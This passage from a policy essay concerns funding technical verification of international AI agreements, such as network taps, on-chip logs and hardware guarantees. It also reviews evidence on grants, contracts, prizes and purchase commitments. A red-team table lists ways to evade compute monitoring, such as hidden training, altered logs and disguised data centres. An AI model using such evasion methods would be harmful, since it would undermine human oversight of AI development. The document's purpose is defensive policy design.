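Whistle-blowing makes the technical verification methods stronger. Anyone who wants to defeat a network tap has to find its flaws, alter the equipment and keep the tampering secret, and every accomplice is another person who might report it.

### How it compares with a nuclear test ban

Verifying an AI agreement requires access and cooperation that the 1963 nuclear test ban did not. A data centre emits no signal comparable to the seismic waves from a nuclear test, and an outsider cannot tell from a large power load whether it is training an AI model or running a weather forecast. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that any trained expert can check against an objective standard, while experts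 do not yet agree on how to tell whether an AI system is dangerous.

Counting the operations in a training run avoids part of this difficulty, since the count is at least objective. But once a model exists, someone can copy it in minutes onto machines that no inspector has counted. Better algorithms also reach the same ability with fewer operations, so states would have to keep lowering the limit and monitoring smaller sites. Seismologists had an easier task, because the size of a worrying explosion stayed about the same while their instruments improved.

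Inspectors of AI do have one advantage over monitors of nuclear tests, which are over before anybody detects them. A large training run lasts for weeks or months, so other states could object before it finishes. Baker and colleagues expect compliance verification to work only for the most advanced systems and only for a while. During that time, governments could study new abilities and prepare defences before the abilities spread.

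### Who pays for this research

Most of the grants that Baker and colleagues list for this research came from private donors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $4.1 million for flexHEGs in 2024. In 2025 Longview Philanthropy announced funding for hardware mechanisms, which was expected to total between $2 million and $10 million, though not all of it was for verification research.

The clearest examples of public support are British. ARIA commissioned a three-part study of flexHEGs, which begins with Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*. Its four authors include David Dalrymple and Nora Ammann, the first two directors of Safeguarded AI. The AI Security Institute has run a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined that used confidential computing to evaluate a model privately. In the United States, none of AI Forge's published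 challenges is about checking another country's data centres. One does involve recording where a system's parts came from, which might help an inspector.

Two small companies are now testing verification equipment. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the Sheffield engineering firm Amodo, says the firm is combining network taps with repeated computation on a rack of Nvidia chips. The start-up Lucid Computing runs a test site where a red team funded by a government, which Amodo does not name, controls the test plan and publishes the failures along with the successes.

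In *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* (2026), Tom Milton, who runs Amodo, estimates that the world has spent less than £15 million on technical research into verifying AI agreements and has about 15 engineers working on it full-time. If he is right, all governments together have spent less than that, apart from any secret work. VELA's work on seismology alone had cost about ten times as much by 1970, even without adjusting for inflation. Milton says openly that his firm would gain from more funding, so he has an interest in making the field look neglected. But the field would count as well funded only if the true total were several times his estimate.

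He wants the AI Security Institute to form its own compliance-verification team, offer grants, possibly with ARIA, and hold joint experiments with companies and other governments. He thinks £10 million would be enough to put Britain in the lead. In 2025, Baker and colleagues had already suggested DARPA and the national AI institutes as funders. "Pacing the Frontier" addresses the request to the US government, but its central sentence doesn't specify an agency or a sum. The UN's Scientific Advisory Board has also produced a brief on the subject, which CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI* describes.

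### Spies, secrets and a treaty that may never come

A state that lets foreign devices into its data centres takes a serious risk, because the devices could be used to steal a model worth billions or shut the site down in a crisis. Engineers can reduce the risk by keeping the devices simple, using one published design for everybody, and taking a random sample apart to look for additions. They can also limit how much data leaves the building. If each check returns only "pass" or "fail", 300 checks release 300 bits, while a model with 100 billion eight-bit weights contains 800 billion. A hidden radio transmitter would bypass this limit, so the inspected state needs to examine the equipment as thoroughly as the inspector examines the site.

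Some of this equipment could also give its controllers too much power. A lock that stops chips from being used to break a treaty could disable them for other reasons, and whoever controlled it could threaten a whole country's computing. Requiring several states to approve each use of the lock would help. A simpler precaution is to begin with devices that can observe but not interfere.

Sceptics can fairly add that there is no treaty for this research to support. Governments may never agree on one, and if they do, equipment designed for today's chips may be useless by then. VELA showed that better instruments do not make governments want an agreement, and Harack and colleagues accept that without political will, most AI computing will remain impossible to check.

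I still think the case for starting now is stronger. Governments can negotiate an agreement much faster than engineers can develop the hardware to verify it. If a serious accident led governments to negotiate, they would have to rely on the methods that already worked, which at present are mainly interviews, satellite images and spies. Missile inspection is a more encouraging precedent. New techniques late in the Cold War widened the range of agreements that the two sides could accept, and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty followed in 1987. The early research is also cheap compared with the value of having the option to verify an agreement, and some of it has other uses. A customer might want proof that a cloud company is running the model it advertises, and a government that could check how buyers use exported chips might not need to ban sales to whole countries.

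This argument makes a much stronger case for research and trials than for mass production, because nobody should fit devices to millions of chips for an agreement whose rules do not exist.

### A programme of rival methods

Baker and colleagues recommend developing and piloting the methods first, then having a first-rate red team attack them, and manufacturing only what survives. For the red-teaming, they suggest an international contest run by NIST, or attacks by intelligence agencies. The sketch below follows their order and draws on their list of unsolved problems. I borrowed the division into technical areas from DARPA, and the numbers are only my illustrations.

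| Technical area | What the teams build | What the red team attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Network taps | Devices and software that compare traffic with the declared job | Train a model without producing suspicious traffic |
| Sensors and repeated computation | Power meters, trusted chips and tests for forged records | Pass off old, padded or spliced records as new work |
| On-chip logs | Secure logging that works on existing chips | Alter or suppress the log |
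| Hidden sites | Ways to combine images, power data and sales records | Disguise a small data centre |

Eight teams, two in each area, would first get £250,000 each for six months. The best five would then get £3 million each. An independent evaluator would run a shared cluster of 256 chips, costing about £6 million, and a red team would get £3 million. The total would be £26 million, less than half of Safeguarded AI's budget. The main shortage would be of qualified engineers, since eight teams of three would need 24 and Milton counts about 15 in the world. Most would have to come from computer security, which Baker and colleagues consider the most useful background. The small first awards would give newcomers a chance to show they can do the work.

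For the first three areas, the main measure would be the share of the cluster's capacity that the red team can use secretly. The red team would run a hidden training job on some days and not on others, and the verification teams would have to identify the days with a hidden job. Successive phase gates might require them to detect jobs using 30, 15 and then 5 per cent of capacity. The last figure is slightly below the 5.8 per cent that a violation would need at the site with 50,000 chips. False alarms should count heavily, because if an agreement covered 100 sites and inspectors checked each one monthly, a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent would produce about one wrongful accusation a month.

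A second group of attackers should test the monitoring equipment on the inspected state's behalf by trying to steal data through it. No state would accept a method that leaks its model, even if the method caught every cheat.

The programme should end with several methods rather than a single winner. Three methods that each catch a violation half the time would together catch it 88 per cent of the time if they failed independently. But the taps and the repeated computations might both depend on the same trusted chips for their analysis, so they could fail together. The red team should therefore attack the shared parts early, while there is still time to replace them.

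The last phase would need participants who do not trust one another. Britain held mock weapons inspections at its own sensitive sites in 1988 and 1990 to learn whether it could prove compliance without giving away secrets, and Milton suggests doing the same in British data centres. The Soviet Union and the United States went further by testing nuclear monitoring methods together in their Joint Verification Experiment. A funder could start with its own officials as inspectors, then invite an ally's, and bring in a rival's once the equipment no longer leaked secrets.

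## Grants, contracts, prizes and purchase commitments: how they work and what studies have found

A public funder can pay for a team's work as it proceeds, pay when the team reaches agreed stages, or pay only for a finished result. The choice largely determines who loses money when research fails, and therefore which teams can afford to take part. The table gives the usual terms, most of which are negotiable.

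| Instrument | Who bears the cost of failure | When the money arrives | Who owns the results | How the funder can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | Mostly the funder | As the team spends | Usually the team | Withhold payments or give notice |
| Milestone contract | Both | When the funder accepts each stage | Whoever the contract names | Reject a stage or use a termination clause |
| Other transaction agreement | Negotiable | Negotiable, often at milestones | Negotiable | As agreed |
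| Inducement prize | The entrants | After the result | Usually the entrants | Cancel before anyone wins, if the rules allow |
| Pre-commercial procurement | Both | Phase by phase | The companies, with a licence for the buyer | Leave a company out of the next phase |
| Purchase commitment | The developer | On delivery | Usually the developer | Very difficult once a product qualifies |

### Grants

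A team that works honestly on a grant normally keeps the money even if the project fails. Grants therefore suit research whose results nobody can specify in advance, such as the theoretical work in Britain's Alignment Project.

In return, the funder controls what the money can buy. The British government's model *Grant Funding Agreement* (2025) has separate clauses on eligible spending, annual review, audit, intellectual property and subsidy control (the rules against public money distorting competition between companies). CEOI's *Terms and Conditions* (2024), for British research on satellite instruments, include clawback, which lets a funder recover money already paid, and cover changes in who controls the recipient. A clause on change of control matters for defensive research because a foreign company could otherwise buy the team halfway through.

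ARIA's *Eligible expenditure guidance* allows teams to take out loans but lists interest among the costs that ARIA will not pay. A start-up that borrows while it waits for a payment therefore has to cover the interest from other funds.

In the United States, the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 lets universities and small companies own the inventions they make with federal grants or contracts, while the government gets a free licence to use them. A funder that wants broader rights has to ask for them, as DARPA did when it told AI Forge applicants to expect open-source release.

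### Research contracts and ARIA's exemption

Under a contract, the state buys a product or service. If it pays by milestone, it can refuse to pay for a stage that fails the agreed test, so the team shares the risk. Good tests are hard to write because an easy milestone offers no protection, and a fixed one may become pointless if AI improves faster than expected.

Britain's £180 million Sovereign AI R&D Procurement Programme announced its first two contracts on 2 December 2026. According to the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs*, the defence company Arondite will get £3.1 million to let the armed forces change AI models without replacing the systems around them. Doubleword will get £2 million over 18 months to run openly available models for government on British computers, and aims to halve the cost of each unit of AI output. Both companies keep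 their intellectual property.

Arondite's project will help the armed forces use AI and Doubleword's will make AI cheaper to run, so neither is defensive AI technology. The two contracts total less than 3 per cent of the budget, and the next round was due to open on 7 December, so the scheme could still fund defensive tools. It would suit tools that already work in a laboratory, because it focuses on technology ready for trials in real settings.

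Most British public bodies have to follow the *Procurement Act 2023* when they buy goods or services. Its main rules took effect in February 2025. The Act makes ARIA an "excluded authority", along with MI5, MI6 and GCHQ, so ARIA can choose a supplier without following the Act's procedures. ARIA (2024) says open competition is its default, but it allows direct awards in some circumstances.

This exemption has a limited effect because the Act already leaves out ordinary research grants, whoever makes them. The Act covers contracts to supply goods, services or works to a public body, and it exempts research services intended to benefit the public. ARIA therefore gains most from its exemption when it buys something that might not count as research, such as computing or security testing. Safeguarded AI's red team, for example, works under a service contract rather than a grant.

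Freedom from Treasury approvals is probably more valuable. The *ARIA Framework Agreement* (2023), between the agency and the science department (DSIT), requires Treasury approval for only one business case, covering the whole multi-year settlement announced in 2020. British public bodies normally need permission for "novel" or "contentious" spending, but under the agreement, ARIA's investments in novel or contentious research should not count as such spending. This helps explain how three officials could cancel an £18 million award so quickly.

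ARIA is also exempt from the Freedom of Information Act. It has to publish who receives its programme funding, except where national security is at stake, but outsiders cannot use the Act to make it explain why it closed a project.

### Other transaction agreements

Ordinary US procurement contracts carry accounting and ownership rules that many commercial companies dislike. Congress let NASA make agreements called "other transactions" in 1958 and gave DARPA a similar power in 1989. In these agreements, the parties negotiate payment, ownership and termination, and the Bayh-Dole Act, which covers patent rights in federally funded inventions, does not apply.

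Section 4022 of title 10 of the US Code lets the Defense Department fund prototypes this way. If a prototype succeeds, the department can give the team a production contract without another competition, provided it originally chose the team competitively. This gives developers good reason to invest their own money. The Defense Innovation Unit, which took the vulnerability finder Mayhem from trials to a five-year contract, relies heavily on such agreements.

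In April 2026, IARPA announced five AI programmes under prototype agreements. They cover tools for designing circuits, analysing satellite data, interpreting coded language, working out where a video was filmed, and assessing neurological conditions from video (Smith, 2026, *IARPA Unveils Five AI-Focused Research Programs to Advance Intelligence Capabilities*). None of the five is for defending people against AI or attackers who use it.

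A project has to meet at least one of three conditions:

- A non-traditional defence contractor or a non-profit research institution takes a significant part.
- Every significant participant outside the federal government is a small business or a non-traditional contractor.
- Non-federal sources pay at least a third of the cost.

A traditional contractor can therefore qualify by giving a start-up a significant role, or by raising $3 million of a $9 million project's cost from non-federal sources. Even a very large technology company may count as "non-traditional", because the definition depends on whether a company has recently held contracts under the full federal cost-accounting standards, not on its size.

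The flexibility carries a risk because standard terms protect a funder that negotiates badly. Without them, a programme manager who forgets to secure the right to test or modify a tool may have to pay for that right later. Small companies without lawyers can make similar mistakes.

### Inducement prizes

With a prize, the government pays to run the contest but doesn't pay for failed research. US law generally prevents an agency from taking rights in an entrant's intellectual property without written consent. DARPA can still make consent a condition of entry, and the AI Cyber Challenge's open-source rule worked similarly.

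ExecutiveGov reported that in June 2026 the US Army opened xTech|Inversion, a $1 million competition in which small businesses explain how they would commercialise 16 sets of Army-owned inventions. The competition has little to do with defence against AI.

Prizes can attract far more money than they pay out. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen spent more than $20 million on the spacecraft that won the $10 million Ansari X Prize in 2004. He could afford to lose that much, but few teams could. Even the most famous prize came with funding for work in progress. In 1714 the British Parliament offered up to £20,000 for a way to find longitude at sea, and from 1737 the officials in charge paid the clockmaker John Harrison advances to keep him working. DARPA paid the finalists in the AI Cyber Challenge for the same reason.

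### Pre-commercial procurement in Europe

In 2007 the European Commission set out pre-commercial procurement, in which several companies start on the same problem, usually with a design study. The buyer then pays fewer of them to build prototypes, and fewer still to test a small batch. Each phase is a separate order for work, so the buyer can drop a company at the end of a phase without terminating a contract. The Commission advises keeping at least two companies to the end, which leaves the buyer with a choice of suppliers.

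In pre-commercial procurement, companies keep their intellectual property and in return charge less than they would for results that belonged only to the buyer. The EU's procurement directive applies to research services only if the buyer keeps all the benefits for its own use and pays the whole cost. Pre-commercial procurement falls outside the directive because the buyer and the companies share the benefits.

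Germany has two agencies that use this method. SPRIND, its agency for breakthrough innovation, runs challenges in which a jury decides who continues after each stage. One that began in 2024 paid teams to detect and prevent deepfakes. Many of SPRIND's other challenges, such as one on antiviral drugs, are unrelated to AI. Cyberagentur, founded by the defence and interior ministries in 2020, has used the method for research on protecting critical systems from cyberattack.

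The main weakness of pre-commercial procurement is that it covers development but not large purchases. A buyer that wants 10,000 units has to hold a new competition, which the developer may lose. An American company with a successful prototype agreement can go straight to production.

### Purchase commitments

A purchase commitment assures developers of a buyer but leaves them to finance the research. In the best-known example, five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion in 2007 for vaccines against pneumococcal disease. Manufacturers that joined received $7 a dose for part of their supply and agreed to sell the rest to poorer countries for no more than $3.50.

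In November 2025 the British government announced a commitment to buy up to £100 million of AI chips from British companies if the chips meet a required standard. This is industrial policy rather than defence. The Sovereign AI contracts pay for development but include no announced promise to buy the finished product in quantity.

Purchase commitments suit equipment better than software. A government could promise to buy 2,000 tamper-resistant network taps at £10,000 each, but extra copies of a program cost almost nothing to make, so paying per copy makes little sense. For software, a funder can pay each time a hospital or water company adopts the tool. DARPA has taken a similar approach with its $1.4 million for integration.

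The government also has to specify what it will buy before the product exists. If it promises to buy any tap that passes a fixed list of tests, it may have to pay £20 million for taps that an attacker can defeat in a way the tests don't cover. It could instead require the tap to survive six weeks of attack by a named red team, but developers would invest less because they would worry that the red team might be unreasonable.

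For AI agreements, the promise to buy might also depend on a treaty. If a company thinks there is a 10% chance of a treaty that requires the taps, it will value £20 million of conditional sales at about £2 million, before production costs. That would probably not pay for much research, so the state would still have to fund the early work directly.

### One £10 million project, paid in three ways

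Suppose a small company needs two years and £10 million to build a defensive tool, and spends £1.25 million a quarter. The state could offer a grant paid quarterly in arrears, four half-yearly milestone payments of £2.5 million each, or a £10 million prize at the end. The table assumes prompt payment and excludes administrative costs.

| How the state pays | Most the company must finance at once | State's loss if the project fails after one year | State's loss if it fails the final test |
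|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | £1.25m | £5m | £10m |
| Four milestones | £2.5m | £2.5m | £7.5m |
| Prize | £10m | Nothing | Nothing |

Suppose the state backs three such companies and all of them fail the final test. With grants, the state loses £30 million and the companies lose nothing. With milestone payments, the state loses £22.5 million and the companies lose £7.5 million between them. With a prize, the state loses nothing and the companies lose £30 million between them.

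A start-up with £2 million in the bank could barely manage the grant. If the state took two months to pay a claim, the company would have spent £2.08 million before the money arrived, which is more than it has. Under the milestone scheme, it would need an investor to cover its spending between payments. Paying £1.25 million at each of eight milestones would solve this problem, but somebody would have to write and judge twice as many tests.

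The example has so far ignored whether a company would enter, which is why the prize looks cheap for the state. If the company has a 20 per cent chance of success, a £10 million prize is worth £2 million to it on average, but the work costs £10 million. The company would need a £50 million prize to break even, or about £58 million if its investors want a return of 15 per cent a year. The state would then pay £11.5 million on average, more than the grant would cost.

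A prize therefore does not make risky research cheaper unless entrants have other reasons to take part or know more about their own chances than the state does. Entrants quite often do know more. A company that is certain its method works will compete for a prize even when reviewers would have refused it a grant.

### What studies of grants found

The effect of a grant is hard to measure because funders choose applicants who look likely to succeed. *Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017) addressed this by applying a regression discontinuity design to the US Department of Energy's grants to small firms. Officials ranked the applicants in each competition, and the budget determined how many won. Firms just above the cut-off should be much like those just below it, so a difference in their later results probably comes from the grant.

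The data covered more than 7,000 firms that applied between 1983 and 2013. A first award, usually about $150,000, roughly doubled a firm's chance of raising venture capital. In an earlier version of the study, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation*, Howell (2014) found that the chance rose from 10 to 19 per cent. Patents and revenue also rose, and firms that were short of money gained most. The awards seem to have helped because they paid for prototypes, rather than because winning impressed investors.

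The second award, of about $1 million, had no measurable effect except a small increase in patents weighted by citations. According to Howell's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy* (NBER), almost 40 per cent of first-round winners never applied for it. Firms with venture capital were more likely than others not to apply. The rules discouraged them by barring applicants from changing their business strategy or being more than half owned by investors.

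This complicates the case for making small first awards and then larger ones to the best teams, because that approach assumes the best teams will still want the money. A defensive AI programme could easily have the same problem, since a team that does well in the first phase may receive an offer from an investor or an AI company. The funder may then give its largest awards to the teams with the fewest alternatives. Offering the second award quickly and letting teams change their plans would reduce this risk.

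Studies that look only at grant recipients also miss part of the benefit. Myers and Lanahan's *Estimating Spillovers from Publicly Funded R&D* compared areas affected differently by US states' policies of matching federal energy grants. It estimated that for every patent a recipient produced, others who learned from the work produced three more. About 40 per cent of this extra benefit went to other countries, which supports the argument that each government has too little reason to pay for such research alone.

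### Open calls and narrow ones

*Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) examines how precisely a funder should specify what it wants. The US Air Force had long asked small firms for specific things, such as a replacement for silver paint on aircraft. From 2018 it also ran open competitions, in which firms could propose anything they thought the Air Force might need. The same kind of panel judged both types of proposal.

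The researchers again compared firms just above and below the cut-off. Their main sample was 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won such an award. Three evaluators scored each proposal independently. For 81 per cent of applicants, at least one score fell on the opposite side of the cut-off from the final result, so it would have been difficult for one evaluator to lift a favoured firm above it.

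| Outcome by early 2023 | Increase from winning an open award | Approximate sample average |
|---|---|---|
| Military contract outside the small-business programme | 11.4 percentage points | 17% |
| Venture capital | 12 points | 7% |
| Any patent | 8.9 points | 11% |
| Highly original patent | 7 points | 4% |

Winning a conventional award had no positive effect on any of these, even though it was worth about $150,000, compared with $50,000 for an open award. It did make a firm more likely to win further awards from the same small-business programme. The Defense Department does not want this, because some firms live on such awards without producing anything the forces use. The open awards cost about $440,000 for every additional firm that won an ordinary military contract.

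The open calls attracted younger firms with less defence experience, which could explain their better results. But open calls also worked better than conventional ones among firms that had previously applied to the conventional programme, and conventional awards on less specific topics did lead to more patents. Howell and her co-authors reasonably conclude that openness itself helped. They suggest that it let firms offer technologies the military did not know about, in the hope of winning a much larger contract later.

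This finding applies only partly to defensive AI. Many open-call firms were adapting products they were already developing for civilian customers. A tool for inspecting another country's data centre has no such customers, so an open call might attract few useful proposals. Most of the programmes discussed here also fall between the Air Force's two approaches. For example, DARPA told the AI Cyber Challenge teams exactly what their systems had to achieve but let them choose the method. The study did not test that combination.

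### ARPA-E and the conditions for an ARPA

ARPA-E, created in 2009, applies the DARPA model to energy. *Patenting and business outcomes for cleantech startups funded by ARPA-E* (Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues, 2020) followed 1,287 young American clean-technology companies, 25 of which received ARPA-E awards in 2010. It compared those 25 with several groups, including promising applicants that ARPA-E had rejected and companies funded by another part of the Department of Energy.

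The ARPA-E companies later filed patents at about twice the rate of similar companies, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 3.2 times. The study found no clear advantage over other clean-technology companies in venture capital, survival, or the chance of a sale or stock-market listing, but 25 companies are too few to rule one out. On venture capital, the results were consistent with anything from 30 per cent less to five times as much.

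Goldstein and her co-authors could not use Howell's method because ARPA-E did not rank its applicants. Programme directors chose largely on their own judgement, a freedom that defines ARPA-style agencies but makes them hard to evaluate. The directors may have been good at spotting companies that would have patented anyway. The companies they chose already looked stronger, since 56 per cent had filed a patent before 2010, compared with 38 per cent of rejected applicants. The study adjusted for earlier patents and investment but could not adjust for things only the directors had noticed.

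In 2019, Azoulay and colleagues set three conditions for the ARPA model: a mission, an early-stage technology and a poorly functioning innovation system. Some areas of defensive research fit these conditions better than others. Verifying compliance with AI agreements meets all three. Automatic patching met them in 2014, but by 2026 it was progressing quickly and companies were spending heavily on it. Formal verification of military software is harder to classify, because the main obstacle there is adoption rather than research.

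Goldstein warned against copying the model everywhere, saying in a University of Cambridge announcement that there was no evidence it would work well for funding general science.

### Historical evidence on prizes

In *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (2012), Liam Brunt, Josh Lerner and Tom Nicholas studied the farm machinery competitions that the Royal Agricultural Society of England held from 1839 to 1939. They found that prizes attracted many more entries and raised the quality of patents in the chosen fields, and that medals mattered more than cash. The effect on patents was especially clear during the part of the period when the Society rotated prize categories on a fixed schedule, and so could not simply pick fields that were already advancing quickly.

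Petra Moser and Tom Nicholas (2013), in *Prizes, Publicity and Patents*, studied the Great Exhibition of 1851 in London, where judges awarded medals but no money. US patenting afterwards rose about 40 per cent more in medal-winning technologies than in other exhibited technologies. The exhibitors had already built their inventions, so the result is evidence about publicity rather than promising a reward for future work.

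The economic historian Zorina Khan is much more sceptical. Her research on British, French and American awards found that judges were often inconsistent and favoured well-connected people. Automatic scoring avoids some of these problems, although the Cyber Grand Challenge showed that a scoring formula can also have strange effects.

Both positive studies suggest that a modest but well-publicised prize can achieve more than the money alone would. This probably applies to security research, where reputation matters a lot. It applies less to hardware for verifying AI agreements, because publicity does not cover the cost of chips.

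Evidence on purchase commitments comes mostly from the pneumococcal vaccine scheme. Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder (2020), in *Advance Market Commitments*, compared it with the introduction of rotavirus vaccine, which had no such commitment. Pneumococcal vaccination in the poorer countries caught up with the world average almost five years sooner than rotavirus vaccination did. Because the pneumococcal vaccines were already in late development when the donors made their promise, the scheme is better evidence that a commitment gets factories built than that it produces inventions.

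### Why the results only partly apply to defensive AI

The grant studies measured patents and venture capital, which are poor measures of security. DARPA asked for open-source release in AI Forge and the AI Cyber Challenge, so a team could do what it wanted without filing a patent. Investors may also prefer a company that sells attack tools. One successful newcomer in the Air Force study is Anduril, which won at least $756 million in military contracts by 2023 and went on to build combat drones. That is a success for the Air Force, but a funder can't learn from it how to protect a hospital's computers.

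A funder can use better but more expensive measures, such as how long a red team needs to break a system before and after a project, or how many fixes reach the official code. Even these don't capture the main benefit of a good defence, which is that some attacks never happen.

There are also very few programmes to study. If funding doubled the share of teams whose work reaches regular use, from 20 to 40 per cent, a study would need about 80 funded teams and 80 similar unfunded ones to have a good chance of detecting the difference. The AI Cyber Challenge had seven finalists. Combining programmes would give a larger sample, but they funded very different work over more than a decade, during which AI changed a great deal.

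Howell's method also applies mainly to applicants near the cut-off. It measures the effect of funding one more borderline firm, which helps in deciding whether to expand a programme. It is much less informative about the strongest applicant, which might have succeeded without help or might be the only one worth funding.

Funders could make future studies easier with little extra work. A fund the size of the Alignment Project, which chose 60 projects in its first round, could score every proposal, decide the clear cases as usual, and draw lots among those too close to separate. Researchers could then compare the winners and losers of the draw. One round would not include enough teams for a firm answer, but several funders using the same measures might provide enough within a few years.
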